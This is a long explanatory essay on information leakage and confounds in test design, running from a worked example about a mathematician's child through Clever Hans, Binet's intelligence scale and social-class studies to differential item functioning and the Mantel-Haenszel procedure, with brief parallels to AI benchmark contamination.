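# Information leakage in test design: how family background and other confounds inflate scores

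## What it means for a test to leak: the mathematician's child

Information leakage is a flaw in a test that lets people score well without the ability it is meant to measure, by relying on something else that happens to correlate with the right answers. Psychologists encountered this flaw soon after they began giving intelligence tests in the 1900s, and it is a large part of the long dispute over university admissions tests. Engineers have since found it in benchmarks, the standard sets of problems they use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models.

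Family upbringing is probably the hardest source of leakage to deal with. A good home can give a child real ability, but it can also give her an advantage that only helps on the test, and the two look alike in her score.

Suppose a school wants to find ten-year-olds with a talent for mathematics, and one of its test questions is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The quick way is to pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives fifty pairs that each add up to 101, or 5,050 in total. Two children write 5,050 within a minute, one whose mother is a mathematician and one with nobody at home who cares for the subject. Both deserve the mark, but it is much less clear that the school should draw the same conclusion about their talent.

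A *construct* is the ability or trait that a test's makers set out to measure, which for the school is talent. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) adds that a construct is theoretical and unobservable. The school therefore has to infer talent from the child's answers. A *confound* is something other than the construct that varies with it, or with the right answers, and so can be mistaken for it in the scores. Here the confound is having a mathematician for a parent. A *leak* is a narrower term for a route by which a test taker gains score from information that the intended use of the test assumes is absent, such as when a mother has already shown her daughter the same puzzle. *Background* is the wider term for whatever a taker brings from its upbringing, which includes home and schooling for a child, and training data and the older models from which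 its developers derived it for an AI model.

A confound can exist without any leak. Mathematicians' children may be better at mathematics on average, through inheritance, upbringing or both. *Study: Math-capable parents yield math-capable kids* (Hays, 2016) describes University of Pittsburgh research in which parents' scores on a standardized mathematics test predicted their children's scores on a similar one. Parents and children also resembled each other in their intuitive sense of number, the ability to see that 20 marbles outnumber 10 without counting them. That resemblance is harder to attribute to coaching, though the correlation doesn't show how much is inherited and how much is taught. Whatever the cause, a school that marked down every child with a mathematical parent would risk discounting real talent as well as the leak.

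### Four things the parent may have supplied

The mother may have taught her daughter a real skill at home. The girl understands why the pairing works and can use it on sums she has never seen, such as the numbers from 1 to 60 (thirty pairs of 61, so 1,830) or the odd numbers up to 99 (twenty-five pairs of 100, so 2,500).

Or the mother may have made her familiar with terms and question types. The girl knows what "sum" and "consecutive" mean, and she knows that when an adult asks a ten-year-old to add a hundred numbers, there must be a shortcut. This helps her answer the question but doesn't make her any better at mathematics. Some parents work hard to give their children this sort of advantage. *Genius Revisited Revisited*, an essay about the pupils of a selective New York school, mentions Manhattan parents who train small children on IQ tests to get them into an elite kindergarten. AI developers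 do something similar when they train a model on the test task, which means using problems of the same kind as those on the test but not the test items themselves.

Skill is hard to separate from familiarity, and in mathematics it may be impossible to separate them cleanly. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes this problem in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems meant to test creative problem solving as well as knowledge. It calls background knowledge and creativity "somewhat fungible", since a solver who knows more of the earlier work has less to invent. Similarly, of the two children, a girl whose mother showed her the pairing trick at six and a boy who thinks of it at ten will write the same working. If the school hoped to test invention, it cannot tell from that working which of them invented the trick.

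A cruder form of leakage is for the girl to know the answer already. Her mother may have seen the test paper, or the puzzle may be so familiar in the family that everyone remembers the answer is 5,050. The girl then needs no arithmetic. When a benchmark's items or answers are in a model's training data, researchers call this contamination, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) treats as one form of leakage among others.

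The last possibility is that the test leaks through the examiner. Suppose the test is an interview, and the girl has picked up her mother's way of talking, so that she says "suppose not" where other children say "but what if". The examiner takes this as a sign of talent. He waits a little longer for her reply, nods at a half-right beginning, and gives her the benefit of the doubt at the end, even though she may know no more about the question than other children do.

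The school could roughly tell these apart by changing the test in ways that would not lower a score earned by real skill. Changing the numbers makes a memorised answer useless. Plain wording and a practice session for everybody reduce the advantage of familiarity. Removing names from written papers keeps the examiner from receiving the cue.

### A worked example

How much damage can such an advantage do? Some invented numbers help here. Give every child an ability A, on a scale where the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1 among children of either background. Ten per cent of the children have a mathematician for a parent (write B = 1 for them) and their average ability is 0.3. The rest have B = 0 and average 0. The score is

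S = A + 1.0·B + noise

where the noise is the luck of the day, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Assume that ability and noise both follow the normal bell curve, and that luck has nothing to do with ability. The term 1.0·B is the leak: it adds a full point to the score and leaves ability where it was. (Psychometricians call the part of the differences between scores that comes from such a source construct-irrelevant variance.)

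Two children, one from each background, each score 1.5. Among children of the same background, the variance of the score is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, because variances of independent quantities add. Ability accounts for 1 of that 1.25, or 80%. The best estimate of a child's ability is therefore the average ability for her background, plus 0.8 times the difference between her score and the average score for that background.

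- Without the mathematician parent, the average score is 0, and the estimate is 0 + 0.8 × (1.5 − 0) = 1.20.
- With the parent, the average score is 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3, and the estimate is 0.3 + 0.8 × (1.5 − 1.3) = 0.46.

So the same score of 1.5 means the child is well above average in one case and fairly ordinary in the other.

Now let the school set a pass mark of 1.5. The standard deviation of scores within each background is the square root of 1.25, about 1.118, and a table of the normal curve gives the share of children who lie above the mark. For 1,000 children:

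| | No mathematician parent | Mathematician parent | Mathematician parent, without the 1.0 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of children | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| Average score | 0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Distance up to the pass mark | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Same distance in standard deviations | 1.34 | 0.18 | 1.07 |
| Share who pass | 9.0% | 42.9% | 14.2% |
| Number who pass | 81 | 43 | 14 |

With the leak, 124 children pass, and 43 of them (about 35%) have a mathematician for a parent. Without it, 95 pass, and 14 of them (about 15%) have a mathematician for a parent. About 29 of those 43 children pass only because of the bonus.

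The figure of 15% should still be above 10%, because the mathematicians' children in this example are somewhat more able. If a school wants to select for ability, pushing their share of passes down to 10% in the name of fairness would be overcorrecting. Once the bonus is gone, a score of 1.5 points to slightly higher ability in a child with the parent (0.3 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.26) than in one without (1.20).

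A school that checked its test in the usual way might never notice the leak. Across all the children, the correlation between score and ability is about 0.90 without the leak and 0.87 with it, and most testers would be very happy with either. Only a tenth of the children get the bonus, so it barely changes the overall correlation, and it does its harm near the pass mark.

Testing the children again does not help either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, notes that reliability is necessary but not sufficient, because a test can return the same score every time and still miss part of its construct. In the example, repetition makes the problem worse. If the school averages enough sittings to remove luck, a score of 1.5 means an ability of exactly 1.5 in one child and 0.5 in the other. The gap between these abilities has grown from 0.74 to a full point,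 and the school will be more confident in its result.

### Three claims that one score may support

So far "ability" has meant whatever the school is looking for, and the example has assumed that this excludes the bonus. Whether that assumption is right depends on what the school means to claim about a child who passes, and the school could mean at least three things.

The test might be meant only to measure the skill she has now. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines ability testing this way, as the use of tests to evaluate a person's current performance in a defined domain. If everything the mother supplied was real skill, then the skill to be measured is A + 1.0·B, which includes the bonus, and nothing has leaked. The estimated present skill of the girl who scored 1.5 is 1.3 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.46, compared with 1.20 for the other child. If the school is choosing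 a student for a class that starts next Monday and builds on the pairing trick, she is the better choice.

Or the school might claim that the score measures an aptitude apart from teaching, which the child would have shown whatever home she grew up in. Under that claim, the same point of skill inflates her score even though she learned it honestly, and the estimates return to 0.46 and 1.20. This claim is far more demanding because it assumes that the children had much the same chance to learn, or that the school can allow for the difference. Perhaps no test can fully support it, since every question uses words and numbers that somebody had to teach.

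Perhaps stories of poor prodigies appeal so much because people want to see aptitude separated from upbringing. In *beyond nature and nurture*, Bessis retells the story of Carl Friedrich Gauss, who was born in 1777 to a father who did odd jobs and a mother who could not read. As a teenager, Gauss solved a geometrical problem on which nobody had made progress since the ancient Greeks. A parent's coaching cannot account for that. But ruling out one confound does not show that whatever remains is the construct, so it does not follow that Gauss's genes must account for it. Bessis describes that inference as the logic of a framework that he once relied on and now calls a fallacy.

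The third claim concerns future performance. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) also treats whether a score predicts an AI system's performance in real use as a separate question. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome, such as university grades. For the child, the answer depends on how much of her early advantage lasts. Suppose a fraction c of it remains after five years. Her expected performance is then 0.46 + c, against 1.20 for the other child, and the two are level when c is 0.74. If her classmates learn the same tricks within a year, c is close to 0 and the score overstated her future performance. If her early start leads to better teachers and harder books, the advantage could grow, making c greater than 1. The school can't determine c from the test alone and has to track the children's later performance.

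Real skill is only one of the things that the mother may have supplied, and the others fare differently:

| What the parent supplied | Claim of present skill | Claim of aptitude apart from teaching | Claim of future performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real skill | Not inflated | Inflated | Inflated to the extent that others catch up |
| Familiarity with terms and question types | Inflated, unless the terms are part of the subject | Inflated | Inflated, unless later examinations look the same |
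| The answers | Inflated | Inflated | Inflated |
| A cue to the examiner | Inflated | Inflated | Inflated, unless later examiners respond to the same cue |

The bottom right-hand cell is awkward because the girl's later teachers may also warm to a child who talks like a mathematician. If they do, they will give her good grades, and the interview will have predicted those grades well even if neither has much to do with mathematics. High predictive validity is therefore good evidence for a claim about future grades, but it cannot show that a test is free of leakage for the other two claims.

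### What is legitimately available

Data mining, the search for patterns in data that help to predict something, has a definition of leakage that allows for this dependence on the claim. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the thing to predict) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". The paper derives this definition by first making the goals of the modelling explicit, so someone has to decide what the prediction is for before anyone can tell which information is legitimate. How useful a piece of information is, or even how closely it tracks the target, does not determine whether it is a leak.

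Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, describe a study that tried to predict which patients had hypertension. The model's inputs included whether the patient took drugs for hypertension. That information would not be available for a new patient, and if it were, the prediction would be trivial because a doctor would already have made the diagnosis. However, a health service could properly use the same prescription records to count its existing hypertension patients. Kapoor and Narayanan divide other kinds of leakage into subtypes but not this one, because judging whether information is legitimate takes knowledge of the field and can be highly specific to the problem. They ask researchers to argue that the information they use is legitimate.

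Like the prescription record, the skill the girl learned at home is a leak only for some claims. It is legitimately available when the claim is about her present skill, since that is what the test is meant to measure, but it is a leak when the claim is about her aptitude apart from teaching.

Some people will find this unsatisfying because it seems to make leakage depend on what the testers say they want. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes two relevant philosophical accounts of validity. On a correspondence account, validity is a feature of the instrument or its results, such as a causal connection between the construct and the measurement. The leak in the worked example is then a second causal path, from the parent to the score, that bypasses ability and exists whatever anyone intends. On an argument-based account, validity is a feature of how a score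 is interpreted or used. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the two accounts complementary. That seems right for the child, because the path from parent to score exists regardless of the test's intended use, but that use determines whether the path counts as a fault.

They use the argument-based account themselves and write it as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, implies an inference I. (This A is not the ability A above.) Bolder inferences need more assumptions. They borrow an image from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who compares the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge. If one span fails, the conclusion can fail with it, however sound the others are. For the girl with the mathematician mother, the step from "she scored 1.5" to "she can do these sums" may hold while the step from there to "she has a rare aptitude"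 fails.

When the evidence doesn't support a claim, they advise narrowing the claim until it does, and one of their cases shows how that can work. Researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known benchmark of labelled photographs, by following its original recipe, and the models they tried did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the pictures were collected, rather than to models having adapted to the old test. The *ranking* of the models hardly changed, so a claim about which model is better still held, although a claim about how good each one is did not. The school can't fall back on a claim about ranking, because its bonus goes to only one child in ten and so changes the order of the children.

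The school can commit in advance to what its scores will mean. *EvalSafetyGap* asks those who report a benchmark to state the intended interpretation, the population, how they give the test and the decision it will serve before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in underlying capability. The school might write, "This test, which ten-year-olds sit in silence and teachers mark without names, identifies those who can already do the work of the advanced class." It would then be fine for a mother to teach her child the material, but not to show the child a copy of the answers.

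The school still has to find out whether the test leaks, and it can't do so from the scores alone. Mathematicians' children average 1.3 points more than the others. A true difference of 0.3 with a leak of 1.0 would produce that gap, but so would a true difference of 1.3 with no leak, and the spread of scores and the number of passes would be the same in both cases. To distinguish them, someone has to change the test, or watch what the examiner does, and see whether the gap changes.

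## 1907 to 1931: A horse that read its questioner, and intelligence tests that favoured educated homes

In 1904 Oskar Pfungst, a psychologist in Berlin, investigated a horse called Clever Hans by changing the test and watching the examiner. Hans's owner, Mr. von Osten, had trained him with a kindergarten counting frame and believed the horse could count, add, read, spell, follow the calendar and recognise musical notes. Hans gave most of his answers by tapping with his right forefoot. Several other people could also get correct answers from him, so it didn't look like a trick between Hans and his owner.

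In *Clever Hans* (1907), Pfungst describes a method he called "procedure without knowledge". He set problems whose answers nobody present knew, and compared the results with those for problems whose answers the questioner knew. To test reading, he showed Hans numerals on cards that the people present could not see. To test addition, he and von Osten each whispered one number in the horse's ear, so only Hans could have known the sum.

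| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word on a placard | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst attributed the few successes in the last column to chance. A spelling test showed even more clearly that the horse depended on its questioner. Hans spelled by tapping out each letter's position in a table, and Pfungst made sure he knew the positions of only two letters, "a" and "s". When he asked for "Arm", "Rom" and "Hans", the horse got those two letters right and all the others wrong.

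Hans did suspiciously well on questions about the weekdays of dates, getting 4 of 14 right even though the questioner did not know the answers. His keeper was standing nearby and knew the weekdays, because the dates were all close to the day of the experiment. With more remote dates, the keeper did not know the answers and Hans could not give them. Keeping the answer from the questioner was therefore not enough if someone else in the yard knew it.

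Von Osten thought that Hans could hear questions people said only in their heads. Pfungst instead tested whether Hans relied on sight, by fitting him with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 2 of the 35 trials (6%) in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner despite the blinders. Because Hans wore the blinders in both conditions, discomfort could not explain the failures.

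An earlier test with smaller blinders shows how blocking a leak only partly can produce misleading results. Hans was right in 24% of the 25 trials in which he could not see the questioner, and in 72% of another 39 in which nobody could be sure whether he could. Von Osten counted the uncertain trials as if Hans had seen nothing. That gives about 34 correct answers out of 64, or 53%, which looks like good evidence that Hans could do arithmetic.

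Hans took his cue from the questioner's head movements. After posing a problem, the questioner bent slightly forward to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner unintentionally jerked his head up a little, and Hans stopped. If the jerk came late, Hans might pull back his hoof in the middle of an extra tap, as if he had noticed his own mistake.

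Pfungst then produced the cue on purpose. He asked for 13, stayed bent until he had counted 20 taps, and got 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, held still until 14, and got 14. Hans would even start tapping when Pfungst had asked nothing and only stooped to write a note.

Later tests for leakage follow the same pattern. An investigator can withhold only the suspected information and see whether the score collapses, or withhold the problem but leave the information in place and see whether the score survives. Pfungst did both and also found how the answer physically reached Hans, which left very little to dispute. His case was easy in one respect, because Hans knew no arithmetic and his whole score came from leakage. A child's score usually reflects some real ability, and an investigator cannot remove the effects of her upbringing to see how much of the score remains.

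### An intelligence test without school lessons

In October 1904 the French Minister of Public Instruction appointed a commission on the education of backward children. The commission decided that no child should go into a special class without an examination certifying that, because of the state of his intelligence, he could not profit from ordinary lessons. The psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon proposed a method for this examination, which the commission had not specified.

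*The Development of Intelligence in Children* (Binet and Simon, 1916), an English translation of articles from 1905 to 1911, describes a scale of small problems grouped by age. In the 1911 version, the problems for eight-year-olds include counting backwards from 20 to 0 and repeating five digits. Twelve-year-olds have to produce 60 words in three minutes. Each problem counts for a fifth of a year, and the total gives the child's intellectual level, so a child of eight with a level of ten is two years ahead.

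They wanted to measure intelligence apart from instruction, and Binet objected strongly to examinations that mixed the two. He pointed out that a child who had never been taught fractions would fail a question about them, however intelligent he was. The 1911 revision therefore dropped reading, writing from dictation and copying a sentence. One of Binet's cases suggests that a test could separate intelligence from instruction. A twelve-year-old named Dufour came from an illiterate home in the country, had been ill, and had spent only six months in school. He was in a class far below his age, but his intellectual level was normal, and he soon began to catch up.

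Binet also saw examiners influence children's results. He invited three teachers to his laboratory to judge the intelligence of children they did not know, and noticed that they gave too much help to the ones they had decided were bright. One teacher gave different marks to two children who had answered a question identically, and admitted that he had thought one of them brighter. Binet's rules told examiners to encourage a child without helping and to use the same words with everyone. If a relative whispered an answer, the examiner was to stop the session or send the relative out.

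Repeating the test also raised scores. A colleague tested five children twice, two weeks apart, and on average they passed a little over two more tests the second time, equivalent to about five months of intellectual level. One boy, whom Binet's group had also examined two years before, remembered that the right answer to the question about making change was 16 sous. Five children are far too few for a precise estimate, but two weeks is too short for their intelligence to have grown by that much.

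### Two groups of children in Brussels

All these precautions concerned the examination or the school. Ovide Decroly and Julia Degand, who ran a small private school in Brussels, tried the tests on their own pupils and published the results in 1910. The pupils' parents were well-known doctors, lawyers and university professors. Decroly recalled some fifteen years later, in *At what Age does Intelligence cease to Develop?*, that 13 of the 45 children were one year ahead of the Paris norms, 17 were two years ahead and 9 were three years ahead. He and two other colleagues then tested 80 pupils at a public elementary school in the same city and found them on average about a year behind the Paris norms.

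Binet asked for the original tables and recalculated the private school's results by his own method. He found that the 43 children were a year and a half ahead on average, and none was more than two and a half years ahead. Even with this lower average, the two Brussels groups were roughly two and a half years apart. The comparison is rough because it combines two separate studies, but that is a very large gap for schoolchildren.

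Binet suspected that Decroly and Degand had been slightly too generous as examiners, but by much less than a year and a half. The remaining explanations were the children's social position and their teaching, since the private school had only eight to ten pupils in a class. He thought it would be difficult to separate heredity from education when both favoured the same children.

He found that the Brussels children's largest leads were mostly on tests where language mattered, such as interpreting pictures, defining abstract words and producing 60 words. They were also especially far ahead in naming colours and months, which Binet supposed children learned at home. Their leads were smaller on ten tests, six of which he classed as school exercises.

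The scale was meant to exclude schooling, and the revision removed reading, dictation and copying a sentence. These were among the tests on which privileged children had the smaller lead. Naming the months and producing 60 words stayed in. Removing what children learned at school did not remove the influence of what they learned at home, and may even have given it more weight.

Binet did not think the Brussels results called for any change to the tests. He argued that most of the tests were too easy for these children because the children had the intellectual level of the rich. He therefore treated the gap as a real difference that the scale had measured correctly. That is easier to defend as a claim about the children's present skill than as one about their aptitude apart from teaching.

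### Comparisons in Paris and Breslau

Binet looked for confirmation in Paris. A school director named Morlé tested about fifty pupils at his school and found no relation between their level and their families' means. Binet suspected that the families were too alike for a difference to appear. Morlé then compared 30 children from his school, one of the poorest in the city, with 30 children of the same ages from a school in a better-off district. In the better-off school, 16 children were ahead of their age and 4 were behind, compared with 5 ahead and 12 behind in the poor school. The average gap between the two groups was about three quarters of a year.

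Using one examiner for both schools was an improvement, because a difference in leniency between examiners could no longer produce the gap. Morlé also avoided finding out how well the children were doing in class. But he still knew which school he was in, and Binet had already seen how expectations could alter a mark.

Decroly summarises a similar comparison that the psychologist William Stern and his students made in Breslau in 1912. They tested 150 pupils, some from fee-charging preparatory schools and some from a public elementary school. At seven and at nine, the elementary pupils were about half a year behind. The elementary ten-year-olds were about level with the preparatory nine-year-olds. The preparatory pupils' advantage was again greatest in the verbal tests.

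Stern did not think that heredity explained all such differences, but he gave it more weight in some places than in others. When researchers in Hamburg found large gaps between types of secondary school on a test of definitions, he attributed them to heredity rather than schooling because the fathers' occupations differed so much. Those occupations are weak evidence for heredity over upbringing, since a professor may pass on an aptitude for definitions but also uses many abstract words around his children.

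Some studies found large social differences in the first years of school that had disappeared by the last. Decroly reports Karstadt's explanation that the stronger children of better-off families left elementary school early to prepare for secondary school. The weaker children of those families stayed, so the average gap would have closed even if common schooling had not helped any child catch up.

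### Burt's ranking of single tests

Cyril Burt, psychologist to the London schools, ranked the tests from easiest to hardest separately for better-off and poorer children, then compared each test's position in the two lists. If a test came 33rd for the better-off children and 40th for the poorer ones, he recorded a difference of seven places in favour of the better-off.

According to Decroly, the better-off children did relatively well on tests that required a wide vocabulary, school attainment, verbal memory, or knowledge that cultivated families pass on early. The poorer children did relatively well with money, drawing, weighing, and practical problems such as errands. They were also better at criticising absurd statements and resisting suggestion. In the suggestion test, an examiner shows a child three pairs of lines in which the right-hand line is longer, then three pairs of equal lines,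 and the child has to notice that the pattern has stopped. This test moved ten places in favour of the poorer children, the largest shift of any test in either direction.

Burt's method has a limitation that is easy to overlook. Suppose that better-off children were a full year ahead on every test. Both groups would still find the same tests easy and the same tests hard, the two lists would match, and every difference would be zero. The ranking can therefore show that the gap between the groups varies from test to test, but it can't show how large the gap is overall. Nor does it follow that poorer children beat the better-off at counting coins. They may only have been less far behind there. (Statisticians later dealt with this by comparing children with equal total scores.)

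Burt's pattern also agrees only partly with the one in Brussels:

| Test | Brussels private pupils, compared with Paris norms | Burt's ranking favours |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a picture | Larger lead | Better-off children, by 6 places |
| Producing 60 words | Larger lead | Better-off children, by 5 places |
| Reading | Smaller lead | Better-off children, by 5 places when recalling two facts |
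| Writing from dictation | Smaller lead | Better-off children, by 5 places |
| Arranging weights | Larger lead | Poorer children |
| Knowing the coins | Larger lead | Poorer children |

The two sets of results agree about spoken language but differ on the rest. Perhaps Brussels professors let their children play with coins, or London's poorer children ran more errands than those in Binet's part of Paris. Either way, how much a test favours socially advantaged children seems to depend on what the children taking it do at home and at school.

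Burt concluded that the social differences came mostly from influences since birth rather than from heredity, and that they were fairly small and less important than the differences between individuals of the same class. His money tests fit the first conclusion well, because knowledge of pence and halfpence is almost certainly learned. But his ranking would miss any advantage that raised all the scores together, whether it was inherited or came from better food or smaller classes, so the method doesn't favour either heredity or environment as the explanation for the size of the total gap.

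### Heredity, home and children raised apart from their parents

By the 1920s there was plenty of evidence that children from educated homes scored higher, but researchers agreed very little about why. Burks (1928) observed that hereditarians and environmentalists had both interpreted the same findings in their own favour.

The hereditary explanation is that parents whose abilities helped them into demanding occupations pass on some of those abilities. In that case the tests detect a real difference, and strong language results could reflect inherited verbal talent. The environmental explanation is that the same parents provide books, conversation and small classes, and that their children lead most in language because such homes help most with it. Both explanations are plausible, and they are compatible. Decroly thought that heredity and education both contributed, in proportions that were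 often hard to define.

He suggested adding tests that depended less on language, such as putting pictures in order or opening puzzle boxes. As in Pfungst's method, the examiner removes one suspected advantage and sees how much of the gap remains. But if the gap shrinks, the advantage removed could have come from an inherited talent for language or from a talkative home.

Some tests should include language. Decroly noted that fluency helps a child meet the demands of early schooling, so a poor vocabulary, whatever its cause, may have been relevant to the French commission's decision.

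Researchers could separate the effects of heredity from those of the home by studying children whose biological parents had not raised them, such as adopted children. Leahy (1935) recounts that Burks compared foster children with children living with their own parents, matching the two groups for age, sex and father's occupational status. Among the foster children, the correlations between intelligence and various measures of the foster parents and home averaged only about 0.20, so a typical measure would by itself account for about 4% of the variation in scores (0.20 squared). This supports the hereditary explanation, though several features of a home could together account for more. Frank Freeman's study of foster children in Chicago came out in the same year as Burks's, and its results were so different that Leahy began a new investigation.

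Lawrence (1931), in *An Investigation into the Relation between Intelligence and Inheritance*, a doctoral thesis at the University of London, approached the problem by studying children who had not lived with their parents. A lawyer's child who never hears him speak can't learn his vocabulary from him. If the scores of separated children still rise with the social position of their natural parents, something other than daily life in the parental home must be responsible, most obviously inheritance. If the relation is strong among children raised at home but absent among the separated ones, the home looks more important.

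Separation does not rule out every other explanation. The mother's health and diet during pregnancy may vary with social class, and so may the care a baby receives before leaving her. Those who place the children may choose better homes for the ones with educated parents, so the parents' social position could still affect the children's upbringing. Children whose parents cannot or do not keep them are also not a random sample.

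A weak correlation could also mislead if the separated children came from a narrow range of families. Suppose that parents' social position and children's scores are linearly related and correlate at 0.40 in the whole population. In a group whose parents vary only half as much in social position, the correlation falls to 0.40 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.16 + 0.04), or about 0.21, even though the effects of heredity and the home are unchanged. If agencies turned away the poorest homes, the same arithmetic would apply to Burks's foster families and make the foster home look less important than it is.

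## 1950s to 1990s: Finding the test questions that carry background

Adoption studies and comparisons between schools measured the gap between social classes as a single number, and researchers who agreed on the number could still disagree about its cause. Examining one question at a time seemed more practical. If an educated home helps a child much more with some questions than with others, a test maker can find and replace those questions without first settling how much of intelligence children inherit.

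Burt's ranking of tests had suggested this, but it didn't show the size of the gap. In the 1920s a researcher named Stoke made a similar comparison and also recorded the percentage of each class that passed each item. Macdonald (1957) reviews these studies in *Intelligence and Social Class*, a Glasgow thesis, and reports that Stoke's poorer children beat the better-off ones on only one item, by 4 percentage points. They tied on another and were behind on all the rest.

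### Nine intelligence tests, item by item

In the 1940s, researchers on a project in Chicago went much further. Macdonald thought their most thorough study was Kenneth Eells's doctoral research, which Eells and Davis (1951) presented to a wider public in *Intelligence and cultural differences*. Eells compared about 470 children of high social status with about 700 of low status. The nine- and ten-year-olds took four group intelligence tests, and the thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds took five others. High-status children had a higher average on every test. Among the tests that gave an IQ, the gap was smallest on a non-verbal one.

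The nine tests contained close to a thousand questions. Eells excluded the very easy and very hard ones and those that many children had not reached, then compared the percentage of each group that answered each remaining question correctly. High-status children had a statistically significant lead on about half of the questions for the younger children and about 85% of those for the older ones. More than a third of the questions for the younger children showed no significant gap, compared with only about a tenth of those for the older ones. Questions that used pictures or geometrical designs tended to show the smallest gaps.

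A vocabulary study shows more concretely what the other questions demanded. Stone, another member of the Chicago project, tested children on the kind of words that group intelligence tests commonly use. Half of the words stood for things that could be pictured, and the others were more abstract. At nine and ten, middle-status children led low-status children by about 20 percentage points on both kinds. By thirteen and fourteen, the lead had narrowed on the picturable words but was about 24 points on the abstract ones. Stone thought the poorer children were catching up on the names of things while the others had moved on to words for ideas.

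Eells similarly attributed most of his own results to differences in vocabulary, experience and opportunity. He admitted that some questions did not fit this explanation and suggested that he might lack the insight to see why. Macdonald complained that Eells took too little notice of colleagues who believed that the groups differed in inborn ability.

The complaint has some force. If one group really is more able, for whatever reason, it will do better on nearly every sound question, and a study with enough children will find most of those differences significant. The 85% figure therefore doesn't mean that 85% of the questions were unfair. The variation between questions is more informative, because a general difference in ability doesn't obviously explain why the gap between classes is so much larger for abstract words than for names of objects. That evidence isn't conclusive either, because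 abstract words might simply be a better test of ability.

### What became of the fairer test

Davis and Eells then produced their own intelligence test, with items meant to be fairer to children from different cultures. *A comparison of Davis-Eells and Kuhlmann-Finch scores of children* (1955) tested 194 children from high-status homes and 200 from low-status homes in three cities, using both the Davis-Eells test and an ordinary group test. The results did not support the claim that the new items were fairer.

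The same study also questioned an assumption behind the project, that high- and low-status children hardly differ on average in innate ability. Anyone who calls a test fairer because it shows a smaller gap relies on that assumption. Without it, a test that shows no gap might be measuring very little.

Samuel Messick was a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which developed the SAT, the American university admissions test. His 1995 paper *Validity of Psychological Assessment* described two ways a test can fail to measure its construct. The test can be too broad and pick up something else, which is called construct-irrelevant variance, or too narrow and leave out part of what it should measure, which is called construct under-representation. Messick thought that both threaten every assessment, and that one test can suffer from both.

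Construct-irrelevant variance can lower scores as well as raise them. A history test written in needlessly difficult prose gives weak readers a lower score than their knowledge of history deserves. But a reading passage that some students already know well gives them a higher score than their reading deserves. Messick makes the same point about a musician who has practised the piece set for a sight-reading test. The mathematician's daughter who already knows the puzzle has this kind of advantage.

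Trying to remove irrelevant variance can easily make a test too narrow. Suppose a school wants to measure reasoning, and it counts reasoning with words and reasoning with shapes equally. Give both abilities a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Half of the children come from bookish homes, which add 0.4 to their scores on the verbal half of the test without improving their reasoning. Leaving luck aside, and assuming that the bonus has nothing to do with ability, the two versions of the test compare like this:

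| Test | Bonus in the average score | Correlation with the whole construct |
|---|---|---|
| Words and shapes | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Shapes only | 0 | 0.87 |

Dropping the verbal half removes the bonus completely, but the test then ranks the children less accurately, because a child who reasons well with words and badly with shapes now looks weak. A school that cares most about fairness between the two kinds of home might still accept the loss of accuracy. Rewriting the verbal questions in plainer words would be better, if that removed the bonus and still tested reasoning.

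Someone also has to decide which variance is irrelevant, which Messick calls "a tricky and contentious issue". For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics had defined a broader construct, "mathematical power", that included both. Messick proposed judging such cases by the strength of the evidence and arguments for treating the disputed skill as part of the construct. He also distinguished unwelcome results caused by a faulty test, which testers have to fix, from those that accurately reflect real differences, which are a problem for social policy.

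### Comparing takers with equal scores

Testers began to address the weakness in Eells's percentages by comparing people from different groups who had the same overall score on the test. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call the raw difference between groups on a question the question's *impact*. *Differential item functioning* (DIF) is the difference that remains when testers "compare the comparable" by matching people on overall score.

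Impact can be large even when there is no DIF. Suppose 50% of students with low total scores and 90% of those with high scores answer a question correctly, whichever group they belong to. If 800 of the 1,000 students in one group have high scores, 820 students in that group will get the question right. If only 200 of the 1,000 in the other group have high scores, 580 will. The gap is 24 percentage points, even though students with the same total score are equally likely to answer correctly in either group.

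ETS looks for DIF with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied to test questions. The tester sorts everyone into bands by total score and draws up a small table for each band:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | A | B |
| Focal group (the one that the question may disadvantage) | C | D |

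The odds of a right answer are A/B in the reference group and C/D in the focal group. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio, AD/BC, which is 1 if equal scorers do equally well. With N people in each band, the procedure combines all the bands into a single estimate:

α = Σ(AD/N) ÷ Σ(BC/N)

This is a weighted average of the bands' odds ratios, with each band weighted by BC/N. In any band, AD equals the odds ratio times BC, so the top line adds up the weighted ratios and the bottom line adds up the weights. Bands with more people generally count for more.

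In one band, for example, 80 members of the reference group answer correctly and 20 incorrectly, while 60 members of the focal group answer correctly and 40 incorrectly. The odds of a correct answer are 4 and 1.5, so the odds ratio is 2.67. The formula gives the same ratio, since AD/N is 80 × 40 / 200 = 16 and BC/N is 20 × 60 / 200 = 6.

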